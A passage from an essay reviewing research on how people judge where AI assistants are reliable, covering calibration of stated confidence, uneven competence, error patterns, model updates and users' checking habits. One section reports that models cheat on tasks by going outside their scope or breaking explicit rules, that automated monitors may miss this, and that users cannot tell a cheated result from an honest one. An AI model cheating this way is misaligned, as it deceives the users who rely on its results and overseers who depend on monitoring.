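Teachers and employers can also shape what people believe about an assistant. In *Shaping Credibility Judgments in Human–GenAI Partnership via Weaker LLMs*, Islam, Akgun and Billah (2026) gave students in a university data visualization course a deliberately weak assistant, a small model that runs on a laptop and makes frequent mistakes. They reasoned that students who keep running into errors will get used to checking, whereas a polished commercial assistant can make everything sound certain.

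The researchers randomly assigned students to three groups, which all did the same exercises with the same model. One group had to work out its own approach before consulting the assistant. A second could consult it at any time but had to check its output against the course materials. The third could use it freely. Forty-two students completed questionnaires before, during and after the course, and these included questions about the assistant's credibility.

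After adjustment for where students started, the final credibility scores averaged 5.65 in the group that thought first, 6.22 in the group that had to evaluate the output and 6.60 in the group with free use. Only the difference between the think-first and free-use groups was statistically significant. How students divided work with the assistant didn't measurably change.

The study is better evidence for the exercises than for the weak model. Nobody used a strong model for comparison, and average credibility rose during the first half of the course among students who used the weak one freely. If frequent errors were enough to make people skeptical, it should have fallen. (Reflection prompts and verification tools may have similar effects with other assistants.)

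No one compared students' beliefs with the model's accuracy, so it is unclear whether lower credibility was more accurate. Skepticism learned from a weak model could also be misplaced with a strong one. One student reasoned that if small models make things up so much, bigger ones must be even worse. Bigger models are more reliable on most questions, so a student who believed this would tend to rely too little on a better assistant.

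### Who checks the assistant's account of itself?

A skeptic could object that users would still have to judge whether the assistant is right about its own reliability. If the assistant tells the baker it is 90% sure of its answer about tax, she has no more evidence for that claim than for the answer. She may even be worse off, since readers in a study by Steyvers and colleagues trusted confident wording that carried no information.

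Consulting a second assistant may not help. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, the three models predicted whether a repair would succeed. They agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct.

The best reply is that an assistant's reports about itself are easier to check than its answers, if someone other than the user does the checking. The baker will ask a few tax questions a year and may never learn whether the answers were right. A developer or an independent tester can ask the assistant thousands of questions with known answers and measure how often it is right when it states 90% confidence. If it is right only 60% of the time, the software can show users 60% instead of 90%.

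This can work very well on average. For GPT-5.2-Codex, Kaddour and colleagues applied a standard statistical correction to the reviewers' estimates, and the typical gap between estimate and result fell from 42 points to 1. But this kind of correction doesn't change how the estimates are ranked. The reviewers' discrimination was only 58%, so most of the corrected estimates would be fairly close to the overall success rate of 35%. A user who saw them would, like Marta, know the right average but have little idea which answers to check.

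A correction also applies only to the model and kind of task tested. In Suvarna and colleagues' study, the small model and GLM-5.2 both gave 88% confidence but needed completely different corrections, and all the models were a little more overconfident on the harder set of tasks. Testers would have to work out new corrections for each new version of an assistant.

The objection is therefore strong against confidence that an assistant states in a chat, and much weaker when someone has measured how accurate that confidence is. The mathematics study suggests that even untested confidence can help a user decide what to check first, because it only has to rank the answers usefully. If nobody has tested the assistant on her country's tax rules, the baker can reasonably start by checking the answer it marks as 60% sure, but she shouldn't assume that the one marked 90% is safe.

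## Whether AI errors follow patterns that a person can learn

The three views first disagree about whether an assistant's errors follow patterns a person can learn. Users can learn an assistant's strengths from experience only if its mistakes fall into regions that are few enough to remember, easy enough to describe, and stable enough to be worth learning. For example, a user can remember to check any answer about local tax. If mistakes can turn up anywhere, the baker will learn little from a thousand answers a year beyond the assistant's average accuracy.

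Someone who thinks people misjudge AI can accept that an assistant is more reliable in some regions than others, but argue that people look for those regions in the wrong places because they expect AI to have human strengths and weaknesses. Developers who test an assistant on users' behalf also need such regions to exist, because a correction for overconfidence on tax questions helps only if tax questions have something in common.

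### A line with gaps in it

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans models how uneven competence affects users. He places every task on a line, with similar tasks close together, and assigns each a number as its correct answer. The correct answer moves up and down at random along the line, following a path known as Brownian motion. Neighboring tasks usually have similar answers, but the path is so rough that even a small step can change the answer noticeably.

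The AI knows the correct answer at some points, which lie scattered along the line at random. For a task between two of them, it draws a straight line from one known answer to the other and reads off its guess. If the task is at distance *a* from the known point on one side and *b* from the one on the other, the expected squared error is

error = (a × b) / (a + b).

In a gap 8 units long, that comes to 2 in the middle and 0.875 at one unit from the edge. In a gap 2 units long, it is never more than 0.5. The average over a gap is one-sixth of its length, so long gaps are bad throughout most of their length, not only at the center.

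Users also land in long gaps more often than a list of the gaps would suggest. Gans compares the line to a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 meters. The average span is 5 meters, but people crossing the bridge spend 80% of the walk on the long spans, so the span they are on averages 6.8 meters. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. The effect is stronger when the points are scattered randomly, and the gap around a random task is then on average twice as long as the average gap. A developer who tested the AI with one question from each gap would therefore find only half the error that users encounter.

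In this model, progress means more known points. Doubling the number of pylons leaves spans of 1 and 4 meters, and the walker still spends 80% of her time on the longer ones. The average error falls, but the relative unevenness stays the same. Developers can reduce the unevenness by adding pylons to the longest spans. A new pylon in the middle of an 8-meter span lowers the average error 16 times as much as one in the middle of a 2-meter span, although both would raise the score equally on a test with one question per span.

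### What seeing the gaps is worth

Gans sets the value of an AI's answer at 1 − error/q, where q is the error at which the user would do just as well without the AI. An answer with no error is worth 1, and doing without the AI is worth 0. A user with a perfect reliability map uses the AI only where the error is below q, while a user who can't tell where the AI is unreliable has to use it for everything or for nothing.

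Take a case in which the average error is exactly q. The first user gains nothing on average, so she might as well not bother. By Gans's formulas, the second gains 0.34 per task, and she does it by using the AI for 61% of tasks and leaving out the rest. The same formulas show what happens as the AI improves:

| Known points | Tasks with error above q | Gain without a map | Gain with a perfect map |
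|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 39% | 0 | 0.34 |
| Twice as many | 12% | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Four times as many | 1% | 0.75 | 0.75 |

So although the unevenness never goes away in relative terms, it soon stops mattering to this user, because hardly any tasks are bad enough to avoid and the map is almost useless. Likewise, a walker who considers spans under 6 meters safe needs a map of the original bridge, but not of the one with twice as many pylons.

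Higher stakes can cancel all of this. A user who can tolerate only a quarter as much error is back in the first row of the table, even with four times as many known points. People probably give better assistants more serious work, so they may move down the table much more slowly than the AI improves. The basic model also penalizes errors strictly in proportion to their size. In an extension, Gans adds an extra penalty for large errors, which makes the rare bad gap matter more.

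Few users start with a map, so Gans also studies how quickly a very diligent user could build one. She tests the AI on the task she is least sure about, checks the answer, and assumes that similar tasks are about equally reliable. The number of tests she needs depends on how many ways tasks can differ. Under one standard assumption about a rough map, halving the guaranteed upper limit on her uncertainty takes about four times as many tests if tasks differ in one way, and 64 times as many if they differ in five. The baker's questions differ in subject, country, how recently the rules changed, how much arithmetic they need and how she words them. Someone who feeds the same form into the same template every day can build a map much more easily because the tasks vary so little.

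Gans calls this a speed limit, which is a little misleading, because his theorem guarantees that the diligent tester learns at least this fast and doesn't rule out someone else learning faster. A person who noticed that all the gaps had something in common could skip most of the tests. That can't happen in Gans's model, where the gaps are placed at random and share no feature a person could describe. Experiments are needed to find out whether real errors share such features.

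### Regions with names

In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues tried to teach people where an AI system fails. They used software to find patterns in the system's mistakes and turned them into advice. The lessons didn't make people more accurate when they answered exam questions with help from GPT-3.5. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues re-examined each step to find out why.

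They use two measures to decide whether a group of tasks is worth warning people about. *Coverage* is the share of all the model's errors that fall in the group. The *error ratio* is the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of right ones. For example, Paul's assistant got 10 of 20 unusual tasks wrong and 4 of 80 routine ones. The unusual tasks have a coverage of 71% and an error ratio of 1, so a warning about them would be useful. The routine tasks have an error ratio of about 0.05, so a warning about them would mostly make people doubt right answers.

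A good warning should cover a reasonably high share of the model's errors, and the model should fail on a reasonably high share of the problems it covers. A warning about "complex problems" may cover most of a model's errors, but it also includes many problems the model can solve.

Stringham and colleagues sorted 4,900 school mathematics problems by the skill each one required, using 49 skills from an official curriculum. They looked for skills with an error ratio of at least 0.5, which means the model got at least one in three problems wrong. GPT-3.5 had five such skills, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a better model, had only one, which accounted for 11.2% of its errors.

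Teachable patterns therefore exist, but they leave out most of the errors. Someone who learned GPT-4o's one pattern perfectly would get no warning of the other 89% of its mistakes. A better model may give users fewer regions to remember, but those regions may also account for a smaller share of its errors. Two models are limited evidence for this. The researchers also excluded one skill as an outlier because accuracy on it was 0%, though a warning about that skill would probably be extremely useful to users.

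A pattern can also be too broad to help. On a standard set of exam questions, every mathematics subject met the threshold for an error pattern in GPT-3.5, so the resulting advice is simply not to use it for mathematics. Among the health questions, two subjects met the threshold and accounted for 36.7% of the errors, which is closer to what a user would want to know.

Finding the patterns automatically was harder. Stringham and colleagues compared four methods and scored their descriptions from 1 to 5 on how well they matched the known patterns. For the simplest method, they gave a strong language model all the mistakes and asked what they had in common. Its descriptions scored between 2.2 and 4.5, depending on the subject, which model had made the mistakes, and whether the strong model also saw that model's reasoning. A description that scores 4 is generally good enough to teach from, while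 one that scores 3 often leaves out something important and can mislead. The method behind the 2023 lessons never scored above 3.25, so those lessons may have failed partly because the descriptions were poor.

### Teaching the map to 20 people

Stringham and colleagues also suspected that the 2023 experiment had measured the wrong thing. A person may know that an AI is likely to get a question wrong and still use its answer because she has no better one. They therefore asked people only whether they would use the AI for each question, and compared their choices with whether it answered correctly.

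Twenty people made this choice for 20 questions, studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses, and then went through the same questions again. Eighteen improved, and the average gain was large compared with the differences between people. Those without graduate training in computer science gained 20 percentage points, compared with 11 for the others. People improved even though the lessons used the 2023 descriptions, which were noisy.

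This is encouraging for anyone who wants to tell users where an AI is reliable instead of leaving them to work it out, but the study is small. The researchers recruited doctoral students in language technology and their friends after a trial with online workers produced mostly unusable answers. Everyone saw the same questions twice, with no comparison group that skipped the lessons, so some of the improvement could come from seeing the questions again.

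The average also hides some large losses:

| Subject | Right about the AI before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

Where people got worse, they seem to have applied descriptions to questions they didn't clearly cover. Elementary mathematics is easy to recognize, so people can apply a warning or reassurance about it to the right questions. Other descriptions require more judgment. If the baker learns that her assistant is weak on "questions about regulations", she has to decide whether that includes the size of the allergy notice on her counter. If she guesses wrong, she may be worse off than if she had been taught nothing.

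### Whether progress makes the map unnecessary

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are old models, and some evidence suggests that errors are now too rare for anyone to need a map. SimpleBench has more than 200 text-only trick questions about everyday matters, such as where objects end up and how people behave. It was designed so that ordinary people would beat every model. People averaged 83.7%, though only nine took part. On the SimpleBench website, the statement that they outperformed every model, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, is now crossed out.

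*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder test of the argument. The exam, from Google, has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a photograph have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with one original and three close variations (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The researchers gave the exam to 18 models and measured how often each model was right on a single try, whether it could solve a family at all, and whether it was right consistently across repeated tries and variations.

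The five best models got 96 to 98% of single tries right, and given several attempts, they could solve every family. But when they had to be consistent, they averaged only 85.8%, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Small error rates add up, so a model that was right 97% of the time would get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time if its mistakes came at random.

This kind of failure makes it hard to learn a map of where a model is reliable. The best models don't reliably fail on any family of questions, so a right answer to one question doesn't show that the model will get the next, nearly identical one right, whereas a colleague who can count the mugs in one photograph can count them in the next.

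Kelly and colleagues kept an original question in the exam only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, and only if a failure would look absurd. Because they selected for failures, the exam doesn't measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Such failures also seem to be getting harder to find. Google is offering $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still fail, according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026).

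### The trouble with pictures

The errors on the exam follow a simple pattern. Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of wrong answers came from visual perception, and that letting models reason for longer helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbols. Anyone can remember that an assistant is worse with pictures and can tell whether a question involves one.

Other tests support this. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) tested four models on questions in electrical and computer engineering. In electronics, where every question has a figure, Grok 4 scored 57.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 52.6%. In subjects with mostly written questions, such as algorithm design, all four scored 80 to 87%. Although the samples for each subject are small, the gap is wide.

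In Stringham and colleagues' terms, pictures have high coverage, but their error ratio depends on the task. Suppose a quarter of the questions on Google's exam involved pictures and one of the top models made all of its mistakes there. With 96% right overall, it would still get 84% of the picture questions right. Refusing to use it for pictures would waste many good answers, so checking them makes more sense. Models do much worse at counting in more demanding images. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), their counting accuracy ranged from 4.6 to 27.5%, so even the best model was wrong more than twice for every time it was right.

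A user might still draw the wrong lesson from these failures. *TuringSpace* (2026) gave leading models puzzles to solve by clicking and dragging on a screen, some of which required them to fold or rotate an object mentally. In 35 of the 63 failures on those puzzles, the model misread the picture before it tried to fold or rotate anything. Misreading caused 57.1% of failures across all the puzzles, and the most common mistake was about depth. A user who watched a model fail at the folding and rotation puzzles would probably conclude that it is bad at spatial reasoning. She would then avoid giving it folding puzzles, even ones described in words, but still trust it to say which of two boxes in a photograph is closer.

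Even on tasks that showed the model the results of its own actions, misreading caused 85 of 129 failures. A person who misjudges where a box is will usually notice when she reaches for it, and users may reasonably expect an assistant to notice its mistakes too.

### Updates that move the errors

Teams can keep relying on an outdated idea of who knows what after a member leaves, but they at least know that someone has left. Users may not know that an AI assistant has changed, because its name and interface can stay the same.

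Bansal and colleagues showed in 2019 that people can do worse with an AI system after an update makes it more accurate, because the new version makes mistakes where they had learned to trust the old one. Suppose an assistant gets 20 of the baker's 100 tasks wrong, all of them about tax. She has learned this and checks every tax answer, so she catches all 20. The next version gets 10 wrong, all in converting recipes to larger batches, which the old version always got right. She doesn't check those conversions, so she now accepts 10 wrong answers instead of none.

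Gans looks at the opposite case, assuming that an update never makes any task worse, so whatever the user already trusts remains safe to trust. She can still miss what the update improved. Gans proves that improvements on tasks too far from any she tries don't affect her until she tries less familiar ones. Improvements closer to her usual tasks can affect her sooner, because when the AI does better than she expected on one task, she expects more from it on similar tasks. An old map can therefore lead to overreliance when an update moves the errors and to underreliance when it only removes them.

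Both are possible at the present pace of releases. When Kelly and colleagues chose their exam questions in May and June 2026, they tested them on models including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had the top score. A user who asks three questions a day would see about 500 answers in that time, many from a model that was no longer the newest.

A single update can also change which tasks an AI is bad at. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose measuring a model against people on each kind of task, in standard deviations above or below the human average. Their jaggedness index is how widely those scores spread. A model that beats people by the same amount at everything has an index of 0, however good it is, and would suit users who judge it as they would a person. The researchers worked out two examples:

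| | Mathematics | Visual reasoning | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

Within one model generation, Gemini's visual reasoning rose from about the bottom sixth of people to above average. Someone who had learned not to give it such puzzles would now be wrong to avoid doing so. Its abilities also became more even, which goes against the idea that progress leaves unevenness unchanged. However, Morris and colleagues use these figures to illustrate the method, and two benchmarks can't establish how even a model's abilities are overall.

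### One developer, several maps

A user's experience may also be with a different model from the one she is now using. Developers sell large and small versions side by side, and people often have little reason to notice which one is answering. In Kelly and colleagues' exam, 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could all solve at least 98.5% of the question families when they had several attempts, so a quick trial would make them look almost the same. When they had to be consistent, their scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%.

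Two models from the same developer could also differ in conduct, such as how often they cheat on a task. If the larger model cheated in 5% of its runs and the smaller one in 50%, a user who came to trust the developer's models by using the larger one would greatly underestimate how often the smaller one cheats.

What counts as cheating depends on the tester. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly forbid. AISI treats its cheating rates as lower limits because the automated monitor that reads through what the model did may miss some cases. Users have even less evidence, because they often see only the result, and a result obtained by cheating can look like any other.

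Choosing the strongest model doesn't solve the problem, because a model can be the best overall and still do worse than others at particular tasks. In *HumanSightBench*, GPT-6 Astra did worse than Qwen 3.8 Max at judging color and at finding abstract concepts in images. On the Iranian exams, the four models overlapped only moderately in which questions they got right, scoring 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Much of that agreement presumably came from the 48% of questions that every model got right in both languages. Every model got the question wrong in both languages only 6.5% of the time, so most failures were limited to some of the models.

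Broad entries are the most likely to carry over. Models from several developers and more than one generation are weak with pictures, so the baker can reasonably go on checking figures that any assistant reads off a photographed invoice. Her belief that her assistant converts recipes well is more precise and saves her more time, but it comes from one model, and she would have to test it again on the next.

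## Whether using an assistant corrects what people believe about it

The three views also differ on whether users notice an assistant's errors, which matters because users can't learn from a pattern in errors they never see. People who discover mistakes during ordinary work can learn an assistant's strengths as they learn a colleague's. But if most mistakes stay hidden, people could use an assistant for a year and keep the same wrong mental map, or become more confident in it.

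### Four steps, each of which can fail

A user learns from using an assistant by asking it something, accepting or doubting the answer, finding out whether the answer was right, and adjusting her beliefs about the assistant before she asks again.

People stop asking for things they think the assistant does badly, as Nadia did with Tom and his spreadsheets, so they may never find out that they underrate it. Overrating is easier to correct only when people discover the assistant's mistakes, and often they don't. If the baker accepts a wrong tax threshold, she may hear nothing for a year, and by the time she is fined she may have forgotten where she got the figure.

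Suppose a user gets 200 answers over a few months, 20 of them wrong. She checks the 40 that look doubtful and finds 12 errors, which leaves 8 among the 160 answers she accepted. If she assumes that every answer is right unless she has found otherwise, she will estimate the assistant's accuracy at 94%. If she judges only by the answers she checked, she will estimate it at 70%. The true figure is 90%. She also learns nothing about the 8 errors she missed, which looked right to her. If she always checks tax answers and never checks recipe conversions, her map will improve for tax but not for recipes.

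People can learn something about an adviser when the evidence is good, as most did in Dreyfuss and Raux's 60-decision experiment once the labels were clear. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* describes a study of 89 people who dealt with seven artificial advisers. Some advisers were better than the participants and some worse, and some were overconfident and others cautious. The participants adapted to these differences but used good advice less than they should have. The baker gets much poorer evidence, and how much she gets depends on what she decides to doubt.

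### An answer for every question

People who don't know something can say so or look it up, but an assistant gives them an answer they can accept instead. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how this affects people's willingness to admit they don't know, in five experiments with 3,132 people. All participants got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some could also get advice from an AI model. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions and a model that got nearly all of them wrong.

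In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, and people who could ask it declined 6%. Later experiments paid some participants ten cents for a right answer, took away ten cents for a wrong one, and did neither if they declined. These are the results of the last two, as shares of all the questions:

| | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
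|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request, no money | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Advice on request, money | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Advice shown automatically, no money | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Advice shown automatically, money | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Only one experiment measured confidence. Without money at stake, confidence averaged 30 out of 100 for people without AI and 76 for people with AI. With money at stake, the averages were 38 and 74.

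Money made people a little more careful. When advice was available on request, they asked for it on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and they got more answers right. But people with AI still got only 16% right and 76% wrong, so they lost about 36 cents on average under the payment rule. People without AI lost about 3 cents, and anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

The fall in right answers is more worrying than the fall in "I don't know", because someone with no idea about a film loses little by repeating a guess. Across the unpaid groups, right answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2%, so some people must have given up an answer they knew or could have worked out. Users can most easily catch an error by checking it against what they already know, and these people followed the assistant instead.

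Marcoccia and colleagues argue that accepting the advice can't have been sensible delegation because it was nearly always wrong, but participants didn't know how bad it was. If assistants had usually answered their questions about films correctly before, it was reasonable for them to expect the same again. The researchers also tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which all failed on the hardest one but were often right about the others. Because the advice was designed to be wrong, the study shows what people do with wrong answers, but not how often they get them in ordinary use or whether they would decline as rarely if the advice were usually right. In that case, declining less often would mostly be an improvement. Six questions are also too few to show whether people would have learned to distrust the model.

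Misleading AI answers can also harm medical diagnosis. In a randomized trial with 111 medical students, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026, *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*) found that misleading AI explanations made diagnoses less accurate, while correct explanations brought no significant improvement over having none. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) suggests that one reason people accept misleading answers is that fluent answers remove the feeling of difficulty that normally prompts people to stop and check. Novices seem especially prone to this.

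### Who checks

Users get most of their evidence about an assistant's reliability by checking its answers, so it matters which answers they check. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) had 199 people answer six multiple-choice questions, each next to a chatbot's answer. The chatbot was right on about half of them. Participants could search the web with one click, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

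Eighty-two people opened ordinary web pages for all six questions, 63 opened none, and the other 54 opened them for some questions but not others. Whether the chatbot was wrong had no measurable effect on whether people opened these pages, but people who trusted chatbots more in general checked less. Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the task, so checking may have lowered people's trust. Whichever way the effect ran, people who trusted chatbots more saw less evidence that could change their opinion.

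People did use a kind of mental map. They rated how hard each question was for the chatbot and tended to reject its answers to questions they thought were hard for it. This helped them avoid wrong answers but also led them to reject right ones. The half of participants who got a warm version of the chatbot, which used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!", agreed with its wrong answers more often than those who got a neutral version.

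Checking doesn't always find the error, either. In this experiment, opening more ordinary web pages had no measurable link with accuracy, although consulting other AI tools did. The researchers had written most of the questions so that search results would be confusing, which makes web search look worse than it usually is. But Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, also found that people asked to evaluate chatbots' answers missed well-written errors. These evaluators relied more on how an answer looked as the tasks got denser. The tasks and the scoring method both changed from round to round, so it is hard to say how much of this shift was due to tiredness.

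Checking can also use up the hours an assistant saves, and busy workers are bound to skip some of it, according to Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026). Knowing about AI doesn't prevent such lapses, and Axios mentions a reporter who covered AI and lost a job for publishing quotes that AI had made up. Readers may notice a journalist's mistakes, but the baker may be the only person who sees her assistant's answers.

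### Prompting people to check

People can doubt an answer but often don't, so a reminder might help. Ren (2026), in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, tested this with 342 students at a Chinese university. The students worked on 24 tasks, such as solving logic problems and judging whether claims were credible. For each task, they chose an answer and rated their confidence. One group then gave a final answer without help, while the other two first consulted ChatGPT (GPT-5.4) and could ask up to two follow-up questions.

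One of the ChatGPT groups also had to respond to three questions before finalizing each answer: what their own reason for the answer was, which part of ChatGPT's explanation rested on evidence rather than fluency, and what would make them reject its recommendation.

| | No AI | ChatGPT | ChatGPT and reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers right | 65.8% | 72.4% | 75.1% |
| Rise in confidence (points out of 100) | 1.5 | 8.9 | 5.6 |
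| Wrong recommendations accepted | – | 62.4% | 39.7% |

ChatGPT was right about two-thirds of the time in both groups, so better advice doesn't explain the difference between them. The questions took only about 18 seconds per task, which is little time for rejecting so many more wrong recommendations. However, accuracy improved less. About a third of the recommendations were wrong, so the reflection group avoided about 7 or 8 more of them per 100 tasks, but it got fewer than 3 more answers right. Students must have replaced some bad advice with other wrong answers, or rejected some good advice.

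Ren also concludes that students in the plain ChatGPT group underestimated how much they relied on it, based on their final answers matching ChatGPT's on 59% of tasks. That figure can't be right, because to get 72% right while accepting 62% of ChatGPT's wrong recommendations, they must have agreed with it at least 80% of the time.

Students found out after every task whether they had been right, which is far better feedback than most users get. But Ren reports averages over all 24 tasks, so we can't tell whether students accepted fewer wrong recommendations by the end. That result would be more useful for judging whether experience corrects people's mental maps. The reflection questions may have improved each decision without teaching students anything about ChatGPT that they could use later.

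Developers could also build checking into the assistant. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar had 477 people ask a health assistant one question, which it answered with false information. People found the more conversational version of the assistant more credible, even when it made an absurd claim, such as that ginger can work better than chemotherapy against cancer. Some participants saw an icon warning that the information might be wrong, some had to click a button to verify it, some could choose to click, and the rest had no such option.

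McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that nearly half of the participants verified information when they had the option. Trust fell only among those who clicked; the warning icon alone did not lower it. Some of those who chose to click were probably more skeptical to begin with. Knor, Reiss and colleagues (2026) also found in *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search* that cues to verify didn't make people more likely to do so and can even reduce scrutiny. People were more likely to verify an answer they already doubted.

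A button can therefore make checking easier for someone who already has doubts, but a warning does little to create them. If the baker doesn't doubt the assistant's recipe conversions, a small line of text saying that AI can make mistakes probably won't lead her to check them with a calculator.

### Seeing the error and missing the cause

Even an obvious error may not make a user's mental map more accurate, because she also has to work out what the error implies about the assistant. Ma, Koedinger and Wu (2026), in *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs*, followed 36 graduate students through a semester-long course on data science for product managers. The students analyzed data in Google Colab, an online programming notebook, with help from its built-in Gemini assistant.

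Errors in code are among the most visible, since the program stops and prints a message. The assistant in Colab couldn't see the column names in a student's data unless the student supplied them, so it sometimes made them up, and the code failed. Some of the more experienced students looked up the real name and gave it to the assistant. One novice told it not to use columns that didn't exist, pasted in the error message, and then tried rewording the request. The student said another AI tool could do this, and took more than five failures to realize that the assistant in Colab worked differently.

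The student knew the assistant was wrong but kept trying to fix the wording because of a belief carried over from a different product. The instructor had explained the limitation in a demonstration at the start of the course, with an example of the assistant failing, but many students still assumed the assistant could see their data.

People can also draw too broad a lesson from an error. One student asked for a pie chart with labels and got code that didn't run. The student clicked the "explain error" button once, which didn't help, then settled for a chart without labels and concluded that "it either do the label or a pie". This new belief is almost certainly false, but it will probably last because the student now has no reason to ask for labels again.

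Some things did improve after the demonstration. Students wrote clearer requests and gave the assistant more of the context it needed. They made less progress in getting it to explain code or errors and to criticize results, and used fewer than half of their opportunities to do so. The students also had much more time for the later assignments than for the first one, so the demonstration can't take all the credit. (This comparison relies on labels that a language model gave to students' logged actions, and about 75% of the labels were right in a sample that one of the researchers checked.)

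### Mistaking the assistant's knowledge for one's own

Users can also misjudge an assistant because they lose track of what they knew themselves and what it supplied. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Fisher, Goddu and Keil, who found that searching the internet leads people to overrate how well they can explain things. Researchers usually explain this through transactive memory. People with easy access to a partner's knowledge come to count some of it as their own. The risk may be greater with an assistant, as Marcoccia and colleagues argue, because a search often turns up sources that disagree, while an assistant gives one definite answer.

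How people explain their results can have a similar effect. In Ren's study, students tended to attribute right answers to their own ability and effort, and wrong ones to ChatGPT or the difficulty of the task. This tendency was stronger in the group that had no reflection questions. Blaming ChatGPT for its mistakes is a step toward a more accurate map, but someone who also takes credit for its successes will underestimate the assistant and overestimate her own ability.

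Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, found that people misjudged both how many logic problems they would solve with ChatGPT's help and how many it would solve alone. They gave 246 people 20 problems from the American law school admission test, and everyone had to consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, at least once on each. People made both estimates before and after the test.

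| Problems solved, out of 20 | Estimate before | Estimate after | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with ChatGPT | 16.0 | 16.5 | 13.0 |
| ChatGPT alone | 16.5 | 17.7 | 13.7 |

People overestimated ChatGPT before watching it work on 20 problems, and overestimated it more afterward. This is the most direct evidence here that use can make people's mental maps of an assistant less accurate. The estimates for ChatGPT vary more than numbers between 0 and 20 can, so some people must have entered values outside that range. But the estimate also rose by more than a point in the two groups whose answers varied by a plausible amount, so bad entries probably don't explain the whole rise.

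ChatGPT did help, as people without AI had averaged 9.5 on the same problems in an earlier study. Participants overestimated their own performance, as Fernandes and colleagues stress, but most of this may come from overestimating ChatGPT. They correctly thought they had done slightly worse than ChatGPT would have done alone. If they had known that it would solve about 14 problems, they might have judged their own scores quite well.

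They also had little chance to find out. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, which covers this experiment and a second one, reports that most people rarely sent more than one message per problem. Often they pasted in the problem and took the answer. People had some reason to judge their own performance accurately, because the researchers had promised extra pay for doing so.

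*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) gives a more reassuring result. It tested how well 704 learners, some with AI help and some without, predicted their scores on a six-question final test. On average, every group underestimated its score, by 0.93 questions without AI and 0.53 with AI alone, and the differences between groups could be due to chance. Learners in both of these groups could also tell their right answers from their wrong ones better than chance. Using AI doesn't seem to damage people's sense of what they know in general. In Fernandes and colleagues' study, people had trouble judging work that was partly the assistant's.

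### Whether experienced users do better

Evidence is mixed on whether the people who have used AI assistants most are best at handling the assistants' errors, as we would expect if use corrected their beliefs. In Ren's study, students who had used generative AI more often were slightly more likely to accept its wrong recommendations. Those who rated their AI literacy higher, meaning their ability to evaluate AI's answers and understand its limits, were slightly less likely to do so. Yazan and colleagues found that frequent users of chatbots knew more about them and trusted them more. When the chatbot was wrong, greater knowledge was associated with more right answers and greater trust with fewer, so heavy use could easily have no overall benefit.

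Fernandes and colleagues found that people with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident and judged their own performance less accurately. In Ma and colleagues' class, experience with programming and data predicted students' grades, but experience with language models didn't. This suggests that knowing the subject helps people catch an assistant's mistakes more than knowing the assistant does. For example, an experienced baker will notice if a recipe conversion calls for three kilos of salt, even if she knows little about AI.

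All of these are correlations, and most rely on people's ratings of themselves. A better test would follow the same users for months, regularly ask them where they expect the assistant to succeed, and compare their answers with its results. Ma and colleagues followed their students for long enough, but they mainly studied grades and how students worked, not whether the students' beliefs about Gemini became more accurate.

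In the meantime, the baker could get better evidence by checking some answers at random, including ones that look fine. If she gets a thousand answers a year and checks 100 of them, she will know the assistant's overall accuracy to within about 6 percentage points. At 15 minutes each, the checks would take 25 hours. She would still learn little about which kinds of task the assistant does reliably. With ten kinds of task, she would have about ten checks for each, and a kind that the assistant gets right only 85% of the time would pass all ten about one time in five. She would do better to spend her random checks on the two or three kinds where a mistake would do the most harm.

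## What adolescents can judge, and when that ability develops

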